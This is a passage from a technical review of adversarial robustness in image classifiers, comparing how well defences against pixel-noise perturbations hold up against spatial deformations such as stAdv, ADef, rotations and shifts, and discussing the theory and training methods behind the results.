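| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Xiao's group say the defences keep the success rates of both intensity attacks below 10%. This is true for the digits but not for CIFAR-10, where the rates against PGD-trained networks range from 13.9% to 22.8%.

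It isn't obvious which networks the attacker had access to. The group say they worked in the white-box setting, which suggests they attacked the defended networks directly. But they also say they tested "adversarial examples generated against model A, B, and C", which are the names of the undefended networks.

The intensity results support the second reading. C&W succeeded on at most 4.6% of digits against networks trained with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had found that networks with single-step training and a large bound had no resistance to PGD, so a direct optimisation attack should have succeeded far more often. The success rates of 13.9% and 14.9% against the PGD-trained Wide ResNet also support this reading. Mądry's wide network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 54.2% under direct PGD. The success rates are much closer to 12.7%, as one would expect if the perturbations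 had little effect on the defended network.

Xiao's group therefore probably computed the deformations on undefended networks and then tested them on defended ones. If so, the rates of 28% to 50% understate what an attacker with direct access to the defended networks could achieve. The rates are high for this kind of test, given that stAdv stops deforming an image once the target label is barely ahead on the network it attacks, which leaves little margin for fooling a different network.

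The comparison with intensity attacks has limits. Some of the deformations' apparent successes on CIFAR-10 may be images that the defended network would misclassify anyway. If the C&W rate roughly measures how many, the deformations added about 28 percentage points to the misclassification rate for ResNet-32 and 18 for the Wide ResNet. The intensity attacks also had to stay within the bound that the defences were built for, while stAdv had no limit on displacement.

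For ImageNet, Xiao's group give one example rather than a success rate. They used FGSM, C&W and stAdv to alter a photograph of a cinema so that an undefended Inception-v3 labelled it "missile", then tested the altered images on a publicly available, adversarially trained version of the same network. That version labelled the FGSM and C&W images correctly but still labelled the stAdv image "missile".

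### Blurring the picture first

A defender can also process each picture before classifying it. Xiao's group tested a filter that replaces every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. With this filter, the otherwise undefended networks, which stAdv had fooled almost every time, classified 59% to 80% of the deformed digits correctly, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, they classified 45% and 50% of the deformed images correctly.

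The group reports that the same blurring filter restores accuracy to about 70% on FGSM images, 80% on C&W images and 50% on stAdv images. The stAdv figure is about right for CIFAR-10 but too low for the digits. Blurring therefore helps against both kinds of perturbation, though somewhat less against deformations.

This protection works only if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. Averaging has a known gradient, so an attacker can treat the filter as the network's first layer and compute a deformation against the two together. When Xiao's group did this, stAdv again succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the filter in the same way with intensity perturbations, so the weakness isn't specific to deformations.

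### PGD training and deformed digits

One result from Alaifari and colleagues seems to favour training on intensity perturbations. They trained two small MNIST networks in three ways: on unaltered digits, on PGD perturbations with a bound of 0.3, and on ADef deformations. They then attacked each network directly, with ADef's usual limit of three pixels.

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy on unaltered digits | PGD success | ADef success |
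|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unaltered digits | 98.99% | Not reported | 99.85% |
| A | PGD perturbations | 98.36% | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| A | ADef deformations | 98.95% | 100% | 54.16% |
| B | Unaltered digits | 98.91% | Not reported | 99.51% |
| B | PGD perturbations | 98.74% | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| B | ADef deformations | 98.79% | 100% | 45.07% |

PGD training protected both networks against ADef better than training on ADef itself did. Against the PGD-trained network A, ADef was hardly more successful than the intensity attack used in training. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that intensity defences leave deformations unaddressed. Alaifari's group call the result remarkable, but say that it needs similar tests on ImageNet to be conclusive. They also looked at how large the deformation fields had to be to change the label, and concluded that only the PGD-trained network A was truly robust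 against ADef.

Even that conclusion is open to doubt. When ADef ends up with a field that is too large, a stronger attack might still have found one within three pixels that fools the classifier.

Results from Engstrom and colleagues suggest that such fields are common. When they tested another PGD-trained MNIST network on a grid of 25 plain shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 34.1%. A shift is a very simple displacement field, and the blank margin around a digit means it usually cuts off little or none of the digit. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks weren't identical and the diagonal shifts reach 4.2 pixels, beyond ADef's limit. Still, ADef's success rate of 6.67% probably reflects the attack more than the safety of a PGD-trained network within three pixels.

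### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom's group also tested intensity-trained networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees, alone and combined with the shifts. They didn't include an intensity-trained ImageNet network. The table compares accuracy with that of standard networks:

| Search | MNIST, standard | MNIST, intensity-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, intensity-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
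| None | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random try | 94.2% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Grid, both | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, intensity training made the network much more vulnerable to the full grid search, which reduced its accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. Almost all of the added harm came from shifts, which on their own reduced accuracy to 34.1% for the intensity-trained network and 89.8% for the standard one. The two networks did about equally well under rotations alone.

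On CIFAR-10, intensity training raised accuracy under the full grid from 2.8% to 6.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 percentage points. Under every other search in the table, the intensity-trained network was less accurate than the standard one, partly because it started from a lower accuracy.

Xia and Li cite Engstrom's group as showing that training against intensity perturbations lowers accuracy under rotations and shifts. That fits the digit results well, but in the combined grid search on CIFAR-10 the training slightly improved accuracy. Engstrom's group make the more cautious claim that intensity-trained networks are no more robust to these changes.

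An attacker doesn't need the network's weights to cause these failures. Ten random tries reduced the intensity-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 19.4%, almost the same as the standard network's.

The gradient search gave a different result on CIFAR-10, leaving the standard network with 62.7% accuracy and the intensity-trained one with 33.2%. The intensity-trained network's lower starting accuracy explains some of this gap but not most of it. Gradient search may work better on an intensity-trained network, though it still misses most of the errors that the grid search finds. Someone who used only the gradient search would conclude that intensity training makes a network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, but the grid search shows that both networks are highly vulnerable.

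### Benchmarks with several kinds of attack

The studies above each use their own attacks and networks. Benchmarks for "unforeseen" attacks, which the defender didn't train on, allow a broader comparison. Kang and colleagues built one called ImageNet-UA, which includes their Elastic deformation. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks, at various strengths. They then attacked the networks directly with 200 steps towards a random wrong label.

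A network's score against an attack compares it with networks trained on that same attack. For six sizes of perturbation $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, it is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the tested network at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on the attack at } \varepsilon_k}$$

A score near 100 means the network resists the attack about as well as one trained on it. Without adversarial training, the average score over six unforeseen attacks was 14.0. Intensity training raised this average to 42.3 when the $\ell_\infty$ bound was 4 levels out of 255. The average was lower with larger bounds, at 37.5 for 16 levels and 31.8 for 32, even though the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 at 4 levels to 88.1 at 32. A defender who measured only $\ell_\infty$ robustness would therefore have chosen a network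 that was worse, on average, against the other attacks.

Elastic is only one of the six attacks in that average, and the others include artificial fog and snow, so we can't tell from the average how much of the rise and fall is due to deformations. But Kang's group report that training against $\ell_2$ perturbations, which produced a higher average of 50.7, substantially improved the Elastic score.

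They also give Elastic scores for networks without adversarial training. A standard ResNet-50 scored 24.9. AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered and mixed copies of each picture, raised this to 38.8. More data helped much less. A larger network scored 26.5 after normal training and 29.4 after training on about a billion pictures.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included the deformations Elastic and stAdv, but none of the networks had trained on deformations. Most had trained on perturbations bounded by an $\ell_p$ norm or by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed by a neural network.

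Dai's group score each network much as Kang's group do, but they calculate a separate ratio for each perturbation strength and then average the ratios. Large perturbations therefore count as much as small ones, even where all accuracies are low. The reference network is a ResNet-18 trained on the specific attack being tested.

On average across the 16 networks, Elastic and stAdv were generally the hardest attacks to resist. The best score against Elastic was 38.48, from a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The best score against stAdv was 50.35, from a network trained with LPIPS. These scores mean that the strongest existing defences were about two fifths to one half as accurate as a fairly small network trained directly on the deformations.

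Longer training didn't solve the problem. During LPIPS training, Dai's group tracked the networks' worst score across the 20 strengths of each attack. This score improved over time for every attack except Elastic.

MultiRobustBench leaves out rotations and shifts of the whole picture. Dai's group argue that these are weaker than attacks such as stAdv, which choose a displacement for each pixel. That isn't necessarily true for networks trained against intensity perturbations. Engstrom's grid search reduced one such network to 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhang and Wang's free-form attack, with a budget of 0.3 pixels, reduced one to 45.6%. The grid search allowed much larger movements, so a benchmark without it omits the test on which intensity training does worst.

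*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the most widely used ranking, has leaderboards for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and for common corruptions, such as blur and fog, that aren't tailored to the classifier. It has none for adversarial deformations. Researchers still choose their test networks from it. For example, *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) takes some of its most robust CIFAR-100 networks, which keep 39.18% to 42.66% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, and tests them against attacks that take image compression into account, but not against deformations.

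The measurements in this section therefore come from networks trained by early 2023. Intensity training has improved since Mądry's first networks, but the leaderboards don't show whether resistance to deformations has improved with it.

### How the results change with the size of the movement

CIFAR-10 has the widest range of tests, from movements of a fraction of a pixel to rotations that move the corners by about 11 pixels. Intensity-trained networks start from a lower accuracy, so the table gives the accuracy under attack as a share of the accuracy on unaltered pictures:

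| Test | Movement allowed | Standard network | Intensity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Li, 20 gradient steps | Probably about 0.16 pixels | 8% | 76% |
| Zhang and Wang, 20 gradient steps | 0.3 pixels | 0.1% | 53% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, grid of shifts | 3 pixels along each axis | 71% | 74% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, grid of rotations | 30 degrees | 27% | 26% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, both | 3 pixels and 30 degrees | 3% | 8% |

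Intensity training makes a very large difference in the first two rows of the table and almost none in the last three. The movements in the first two rows are smaller, but they are also free-form fields that the attacker finds with gradients, whereas the larger movements have at most three parameters and the attacker searches them by trial and error. We can't tell from the table alone which of these differences matter.

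Two experiments varied the size of the deformation while keeping its type and the network the same. Zhang and Wang attacked a network trained with Mądry's method, increasing the budget to about one pixel. The network's accuracy had already dropped significantly at half a pixel or less, and more attack steps lowered it further. Kang's group applied Elastic deformations of increasing size to a ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations. This network appeared to resist small deformations well but did not resist large ones.

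Both experiments fit the pattern in the table, although the second used $\ell_2$ rather than $\ell_\infty$ training. Xia and Li's loss plots are also consistent with it. On a VGG-11 network, both of their intensity defences lowered the peaks in the loss as the picture was deformed, but the loss surface was still uneven, especially farther from the original picture.

The results on digits fit the pattern less well. Training against intensity perturbations greatly reduced ADef's success with deformations of up to three pixels, but it made plain shifts of a similar size far more harmful.

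## Why does protection against one kind not guarantee protection against the other?

Intensity defences limit the effect of small changes to every pixel value, but most visible warps change some pixel values a lot, so these defences can't guarantee protection against deformations. This doesn't explain why, in measurements, intensity training helped considerably against warps of a fraction of a pixel but made shifts of handwritten digits more harmful. The training helped against the small warps because of how a network's gradients combine with the slopes in a picture's intensity. Shifts may have become more harmful because of the features that the network relies on.

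### Most warps lie outside the bound

Suppose someone proves that a network gives the same label to every image within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The proof covers a deformation of $x$ only if no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Moving a sharp edge can change a pixel's value by more than that, and one such pixel is enough to put the deformed image outside the bound.

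Judging from measurements by Alaifari and colleagues, the MNIST bound of 0.3 covers displacements of up to about half a pixel, and the ImageNet bound of 4/255 covers displacements of up to about a twentieth of a pixel. ADef's successful attacks typically moved some pixels much farther. Even the mildest of the researchers' deformations of a handwritten 9, which made the classifier label it a 4, changed a pixel value by 0.55, well above the 0.3 bound.

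Conversely, a proof that a classifier withstands all deformations within some displacement limit doesn't cover noise added to a blank area, because no deformation can produce that noise.

This explanation is incomplete, because intensity training can also increase resistance to warps well outside the bound it trained on. Zhang and Wang's warps of up to 0.3 pixels exceed the 8/255 bound in almost any photograph with a clear outline, yet intensity training raised accuracy under them from 0.1% to 45.6% on CIFAR-10.

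### What a small input gradient implies

The chain rule explains why, because it makes the flow gradient $g(u)$ the product of the input gradient and the picture's spatial gradient. For small displacements of a greyscale picture,

$$L(x') - L(x) \approx \sum_u g(u) \cdot t(u), \qquad g(u) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x(u)}\, \nabla x(u)$$

If $s$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the picture, the flow gradient at each pixel is at most $s$ times as long as the input gradient there. It follows that

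$$\Big|\sum_u g(u) \cdot t(u)\Big| \;\le\; \|g\|_2\, \|t\|_2 \;\le\; s\, \|\nabla_x L\|_2\, \|t\|_2$$

Xia and Li derive this bound for more general pairs of norms. They replace $s$ with a constant $C$ that holds for every picture. For greyscale pictures with values from 0 to 1, and the norms used here, $C = \sqrt{2}$ is large enough, because neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1 along each axis.

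If training against intensity changes reduces the input gradient to a tenth of its size at every pixel, the flow gradient also falls to a tenth, even though the training included no warped images. Intensity defences should therefore give some protection against small warps.

A comparison of the worst cases suggests how much. To a first approximation, the largest increases in the loss are

$$\text{noise: } \; \varepsilon \sum_u \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(u)}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{deformation: } \; \delta \sum_u \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(u)}\right| \|\nabla x(u)\|_2$$

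The harm from deformations divided by the harm from noise is $\delta \bar{s} / \varepsilon$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average slope in the picture, weighted towards the pixels to which the network is more sensitive. With Zhang and Wang's budgets of $\delta = 0.3$ pixels and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the two attacks do equal harm if $\bar{s}$ is about 0.1 per pixel. Their intensity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 44.9% accuracy under noise and 45.6% under deformations, which an $\bar{s}$ near 0.1 would account for. On house numbers the deformations did much less harm than the noise, which would make sense if those photographs have gentler slopes. Zhang and Wang don't report the slopes, so this only shows that the explanation is plausible.

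The derivation gives no reason to expect protection against a shift of three pixels. The slope at a pixel depends only on its immediate neighbours, but after the shift the pixel takes its value from three pixels away. Intensity training also keeps the gradient small only near the original picture, and the shifted picture is far from it. The failure of gradient search in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues is consistent with this argument. If the gradient at the original picture doesn't lead an attacker to the harmful rotations and shifts, a small gradient there is little evidence that the classifier is safe from them.

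The bound also works in only one direction. A small input gradient guarantees a small flow gradient, but where neighboring pixels have nearly the same intensity, the flow gradient can be small even if the input gradient is large. This may be why the MNIST networks that Alaifari's group trained on deformations had no resistance to PGD, while their PGD-trained networks resisted ADef.

Xia and Li conclude that penalizing the flow gradient should protect better against deformations than penalizing the input gradient. The inequality proves only that the flow gradient gives a closer estimate of the harm a small warp can do. Whether training with this tighter bound produces a more accurate classifier also depends on the weight of each penalty, how much each reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, and whether small gradients at the training pictures carry over to larger warps and new pictures.

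### Thresholds on handwritten digits

A gradient can even be zero where a warp would have a large effect. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that only three filters in the first layer of a PGD-trained MNIST network had a large weight. Each outputs zero until a pixel value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7.

Most pixels in a digit are 0 or 1. Noise of up to 0.3 can raise a 0 to 0.3 or lower a 1 to 0.7, but it can't push either value across a threshold. Shifting pixels can turn a 0 into a 1, which crosses both thresholds. The filters therefore remove exactly the noise the network trained on but do nothing against movement.

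The thresholds also mislead an attacker who relies on gradients. A background pixel next to a pen stroke has almost no input gradient, so its flow gradient is close to zero, even though moving the stroke onto that pixel would change the network's input completely. This could explain why ADef, which follows the flow gradient, fooled one PGD-trained network on only 6.67% of digits, while a simple grid of shifts fooled a similar network on most of them. This explanation assumes that the network ADef attacked had learned the same kind of thresholds.

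Thresholds don't explain why PGD training left a network more vulnerable to shifts than a standard one. Tramèr and Boneh suggest this may be because resisting noise and resisting shifts require different features.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

They study an artificial task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, which are equally likely. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, and $d$ weak ones, all drawn from normal distributions:

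$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(y,\; \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big), \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{\alpha y}{\sqrt{d}},\; 1\Big) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d$$

The second number in each bracket is the variance, and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 200$, the strong feature averages $+1$ or $-1$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. A weak feature averages only $+0.14$ or $-0.14$ with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label just 56% of the time, but many weak features together predict the label well.

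The intensity attacker may change every feature by up to $2\alpha/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.28, which is exactly enough to reverse the average of each weak feature. The spatial attacker may swap the strong feature with the value at one of $N$ positions, including its own. Shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis allow $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions.

Consider two classifiers. One returns the sign of the strong feature's position, $x_0$. The other adds up the 152 weak features that the spatial attacker can't reach and returns the sign of the sum. These accuracies follow from the assumptions:

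| Classifier | No attack | Noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 92.4% | About 0% |
| Weak features only | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.9% |

Noise of 0.28 lowers the strong feature's average only from 1 to 0.72. The same noise shifts the sum of the weak features to the value expected for the opposite label, so the second classifier is almost always wrong.

A shift doesn't affect the second classifier. An attacker targeting the first classifier has 48 weak features to choose from, each with a 44% chance of having the wrong sign. At least one almost certainly does, and the attacker moves it into the strong feature's place.

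Combining the features in some cleverer way can't solve the problem. Let $E_\infty(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ under the worst noise, and $E_{RT}(f)$ its error rate under the worst rotation or shift. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 states that every classifier for this task satisfies

$$\frac{E_\infty(f) + E_{RT}(f)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\Big)$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of positions $N$ grows. A classifier that always returns $+1$ has an average error of 1/2, so with many positions no classifier does much better than one that ignores its input. The theorem does not specify the size of the last term. For 49 positions, Tramèr and Boneh estimated from 100,000 simulated samples that any classifier's average error is at least about 42.5%, although separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% against either attack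 alone.

The proof uses two attacked inputs that look nearly the same but have opposite labels. The intensity attacker starts with an input labelled $+1$, reverses the weak features and leaves the strong one positive. The spatial attacker starts with an input labelled $-1$, whose weak features are already negative on average, and makes the strong feature look positive. Both times the classifier receives a positive strong feature and negative weak ones, so whichever label it returns is wrong for one of the two inputs.

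To make the strong feature look positive, the spatial attacker swaps its value with that of a weak feature that could pass for a positive strong one. The original value, near $-1$, is unremarkable among the weak features. The more positions there are, the harder it is to detect the swap.

### How far the model resembles real pictures

The theorem treats a rotation or shift as a permutation, which rearranges values without blending them or losing any at the border. Given the label, the weak features are independent and have the same distribution, so rearranging them does not change their joint distribution. A rotation therefore has no effect except to move the strong feature. Rowe and colleagues use the same model and consider it a realistic abstraction of rotating a picture about its centre and copying the nearest pixel.

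The model makes robust classification harder than real pictures do, partly because its strong feature is no larger than the ordinary variation in the weak ones and so is hard to distinguish from them. If the strong feature averaged $+10$ or $-10$ instead, a classifier could use the most extreme value, wherever it appeared, and neither attack would work.

Real shifts also move neighbouring pixels together. A dog's ear stays next to its head, so a network can learn to recognise the ear wherever it appears. In the model, by contrast, the strong feature has no surroundings to help a classifier find it.

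Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, but suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with these distributions. An intensity-trained digit network that relied on a few high-contrast pixels in particular places would fit this account and would also fail when the digit shifts, but the theorem doesn't show that the network works this way.

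### What networks learn from ordinary training

Two studies of random changes suggest that a tension between noise and movement arises even without adversarial training. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared how far a network's output $f$ moves under smooth deformations and under noise:

$$R_f = \frac{\big\langle \|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2 \big\rangle}{\big\langle \|f(x + \eta) - f(x)\|^2 \big\rangle}$$

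Here $\tau x$ is a picture warped by a random smooth field that leaves the border fixed and moves pixels near the centre by about one pixel. The random noise $\eta$ has the same Euclidean length as the change the warp typically causes. The angle brackets stand for the median over pictures and random changes. If $R_f$ is 1, the network is equally sensitive to both. If it is 0.01, the output moves about a tenth as far under the warp as under the noise.

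Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 for every network design and dataset. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks, while a simple network without convolutions ended above 1. Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate on new images was about $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, or 2% for an $R_f$ of 0.01 and 6% for an $R_f$ of 0.1. The logarithms of the error rate and $R_f$ had a correlation of 0.97.

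A low $R_f$ doesn't necessarily mean that the network has become less sensitive to warps. As the number of training images grew, sensitivity to noise always rose, while sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. Petrini's group suggest that an accurate classifier must change its output steeply near the boundaries between classes, which makes it sensitive to noise. The correlation between $R_f$ and accuracy can't establish that a low $R_f$ causes high accuracy.

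In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) traced part of the effect to pooling, in which a layer averages values from neighbouring positions. Averaging discards a feature's exact position, so small movements matter less. They found that networks learn to average this way even in layers not designed for it. In a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training, which brought them closer to plain averages.

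These networks set negative values to zero between layers, which leaves only the positive half of random noise. Noise that averaged zero then averages about 0.4 times its original standard deviation, so it adds up instead of cancelling when the network averages it.

Tomasini's group calculated the size of the effect for a simple task in which a network judges the distance between two bright pixels. Doubling the width of the area that feeds into each value of a layer roughly doubles sensitivity to noise and reduces sensitivity to movement to about a quarter, or to half if the layers also skip positions. The higher sensitivity to noise also appeared in networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, so it isn't just a result of training on clean ones.

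Both studies use random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst ones. Modern networks are fairly steady under a random smooth warp of one pixel, but they lose nearly all their accuracy under a warp of 0.3 pixels chosen by an attacker. The studies therefore explain a tendency in ordinary training better than they explain the results of attacks.

### Training for more and more of one kind

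Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, tested this trade-off in both directions. They trained some networks on pictures randomly rotated over wider and wider ranges, then attacked them with PGD. They trained others against stronger and stronger PGD perturbations, then tested them on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. They report that networks became less resistant to one kind of change as they became more resistant to the other on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

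The next table gives results for VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The PGD bound is 8/255, and the random rotations range over the full 360 degrees.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| PGD on randomly rotated pictures | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
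| PGD, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then PGD | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Random rotations, then a gradually harder mixture | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

PGD training alone hardly changed accuracy under random rotation, which fell from 34.0% to 33.1%. The conflict between the two kinds of protection is much clearer when one network has to learn both. Adding rotations to PGD training raised accuracy on rotated pictures by about 21 percentage points, but lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points and accuracy on unaltered pictures by 25. Training for one and then the other didn't help, because the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first.

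These figures don't depend much on the strength of the attack. In their supplementary material, Kamath's group raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, which lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 45.1% to 43.3%.

The last row of the table comes from a training schedule that increases the difficulty in stages. The rotation range grows from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees in either direction, while the PGD bound grows from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. This schedule gives better results in all three columns than direct training on both, so at least part of the conflict in the fourth row came from the training procedure. Rotation through a full circle is also demanding, since it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8 points even without PGD.

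Kamath's group also prove a trade-off for an artificial task. The strong feature now matches the label with probability $p$, and a rotation rearranges the weak features but leaves the strong one in place. Any classifier then satisfies

$$\text{accuracy under noise} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p} \times \text{accuracy under random rotation}$$

If $p = 0.6$, a classifier that is right on 97% of rotated inputs is right on at most 35% under noise. If $p = 0.95$, a classifier that reads only the strong feature is right 95% of the time under both rotation and noise. The theorem implies a serious conflict only when the strong feature is unreliable. But Tramèr and Boneh's spatial attacker can defeat even a reliable feature by moving it.

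### Is the conflict in the pictures or in the training?

A task can allow a classifier to resist both kinds of change even if networks don't learn to do so. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One class is a white dot ($+1$) on a grey background ($0$), and the other is a black dot ($-1$) on the same background.

Singla's group prove that if a classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the pixel values, and must give the same label wherever the dot moves, it can separate the classes only by their total brightness. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, an attacker can bring the total of the white-dot picture to zero by lowering every pixel by 1/784, which is an invisible change and gets smaller as the picture gets larger. A weighted sum that doesn't have to give the same label when the dot moves can use only the pixel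 where the dot is, and resists much larger changes.

The weakness comes from the classifier's form, because a different rule can resist both attacks. This rule adds the highest pixel value to the lowest and returns "white" if the sum is positive and "black" if it is negative. The dot's position doesn't affect the sum, and noise below 0.5 per pixel can't change its sign.

Yet convolutional networks don't seem to learn such a rule. Singla's group proved that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network trained on these two pictures tells them apart by total brightness. The ordinary shift-invariant network they trained was about as easy to fool as the theory predicts. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they found that making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more resistant to intensity perturbations.

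A network's design also affects how well it resists pixel movement. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) tested networks whose internal responses rotate along with the picture in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*. These were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But Kamath's group saw the same trade-off with noise in networks of this type, so building in the symmetry doesn't remove the trade-off.

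For real pictures, the best test is to compare a network trained against both kinds of attack with two networks trained against one kind each. Rowe's group did this on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for the original and altered pictures. The network trained only on intensity perturbations kept 56.6% accuracy under PGD, and the one trained only on rotations and shifts kept 82.0% under a grid search. The network trained on both kinds and their combinations kept 54.0% under PGD and 76.0% under the grid search.

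The average error was therefore 35.0% for the single network and 30.7% for the two specialists, a difference of about 4 percentage points. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the average error rises from below 10% to at least 42.5%. So most of the conflict in that task is absent from CIFAR-10, at least for these attacks. The remaining 4 points could come from a real conflict in the pictures or from a limitation of the network and its training, and the experiment can't show which.

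## How can a classifier be trained to resist deformations?

Training can make a network much more resistant to the movements it trains on. Engstrom and colleagues raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under their grid of rotations and shifts from 3% to 82%, partly by having the trained network vote over several copies of each picture. The evidence for free-form displacement fields is weaker, because researchers have tested the defences designed for them against only a few attacks, some of which look weak.

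### Training on deformed pictures

Mądry's min-max training works with any set of allowed changes, so a defender can search for displacement fields instead of noise:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|t(u)\|_2 \le \delta \text{ for all } u} L_\theta(x', y) \Big], \qquad x'(u) = x\big(u + t(u)\big)$$

In *deformation training*, the defender looks for a harmful deformation field for each picture in a batch, then updates the weights on the warped copies. Xia and Li used seven steps of their multi-step attack, with the same budget of 0.01 as in their tests. Each update therefore takes eight gradient calculations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, whereas ordinary training takes one.

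Xia and Li object to this drawback and to the risk that the network learns to resist only the attack it trained on. Alaifari's group had already found that networks trained on ADef's deformations still failed against ADef on about half of the digits.

### Penalising the flow gradient

Xia and Li's alternative doesn't search for deformations at all. It adds the squared length of the flow gradient to the training loss:

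$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{t} L(x', y)\big|_{t=0}\big\|_2^2$$

Shortening the flow gradient limits the harm that any small field can do, whatever its direction.

One training step works as follows:

1. The program warps each picture with a field of zeros. The picture stays the same, but the program can now calculate how each pixel would change if its source point moved.
2. It computes the loss, then works backwards through the network and the interpolation formula to obtain the flow gradient.
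3. It squares the entries of the flow gradient, adds them up, multiplies the total by $\lambda$ and adds the result to the loss.
4. It works backwards again, this time through the gradient calculation as well, to find how each weight affects the total. It then updates the weights.

Each step takes more computation than in ordinary training because of the second backward pass, but the method doesn't run a seven-step search. Xia and Li don't report training times.

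For a greyscale picture, the chain rule turns the penalty into

$$\lambda \sum_u \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(u)}\right)^2 \|\nabla x(u)\|_2^2$$

This is a penalty on the input gradient that weights each pixel by the square of the local slope. A pixel where the brightness changes by 0.4 per pixel counts 100 times as much as one where it changes by 0.04. The network can remain sensitive to noise in flat areas, since no deformation can produce such noise.

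The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the same four searches as before. Without a defence, its accuracy was 7.2% under the 20-step attack and 14.9% under the stAdv objective.

| Training | Unaltered | Single step | 20 steps | stAdv objective | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformation training | 83.7% | 72.0% | 67.9% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Flow penalty, $\lambda = 400$ | 83.0% | 63.3% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 54.2% |
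| Flow penalty, $\lambda = 700$ | 80.4% | 63.7% | 59.6% | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Flow penalty, $\lambda = 1000$ | 79.0% | 63.8% | 60.2% | 69.1% | 58.4% |
| Both, $\lambda = 400$ | 82.8% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 76.3% | 64.7% |
| Both, $\lambda = 1000$ | 78.6% | 68.3% | 65.9% | 75.1% | 63.5% |

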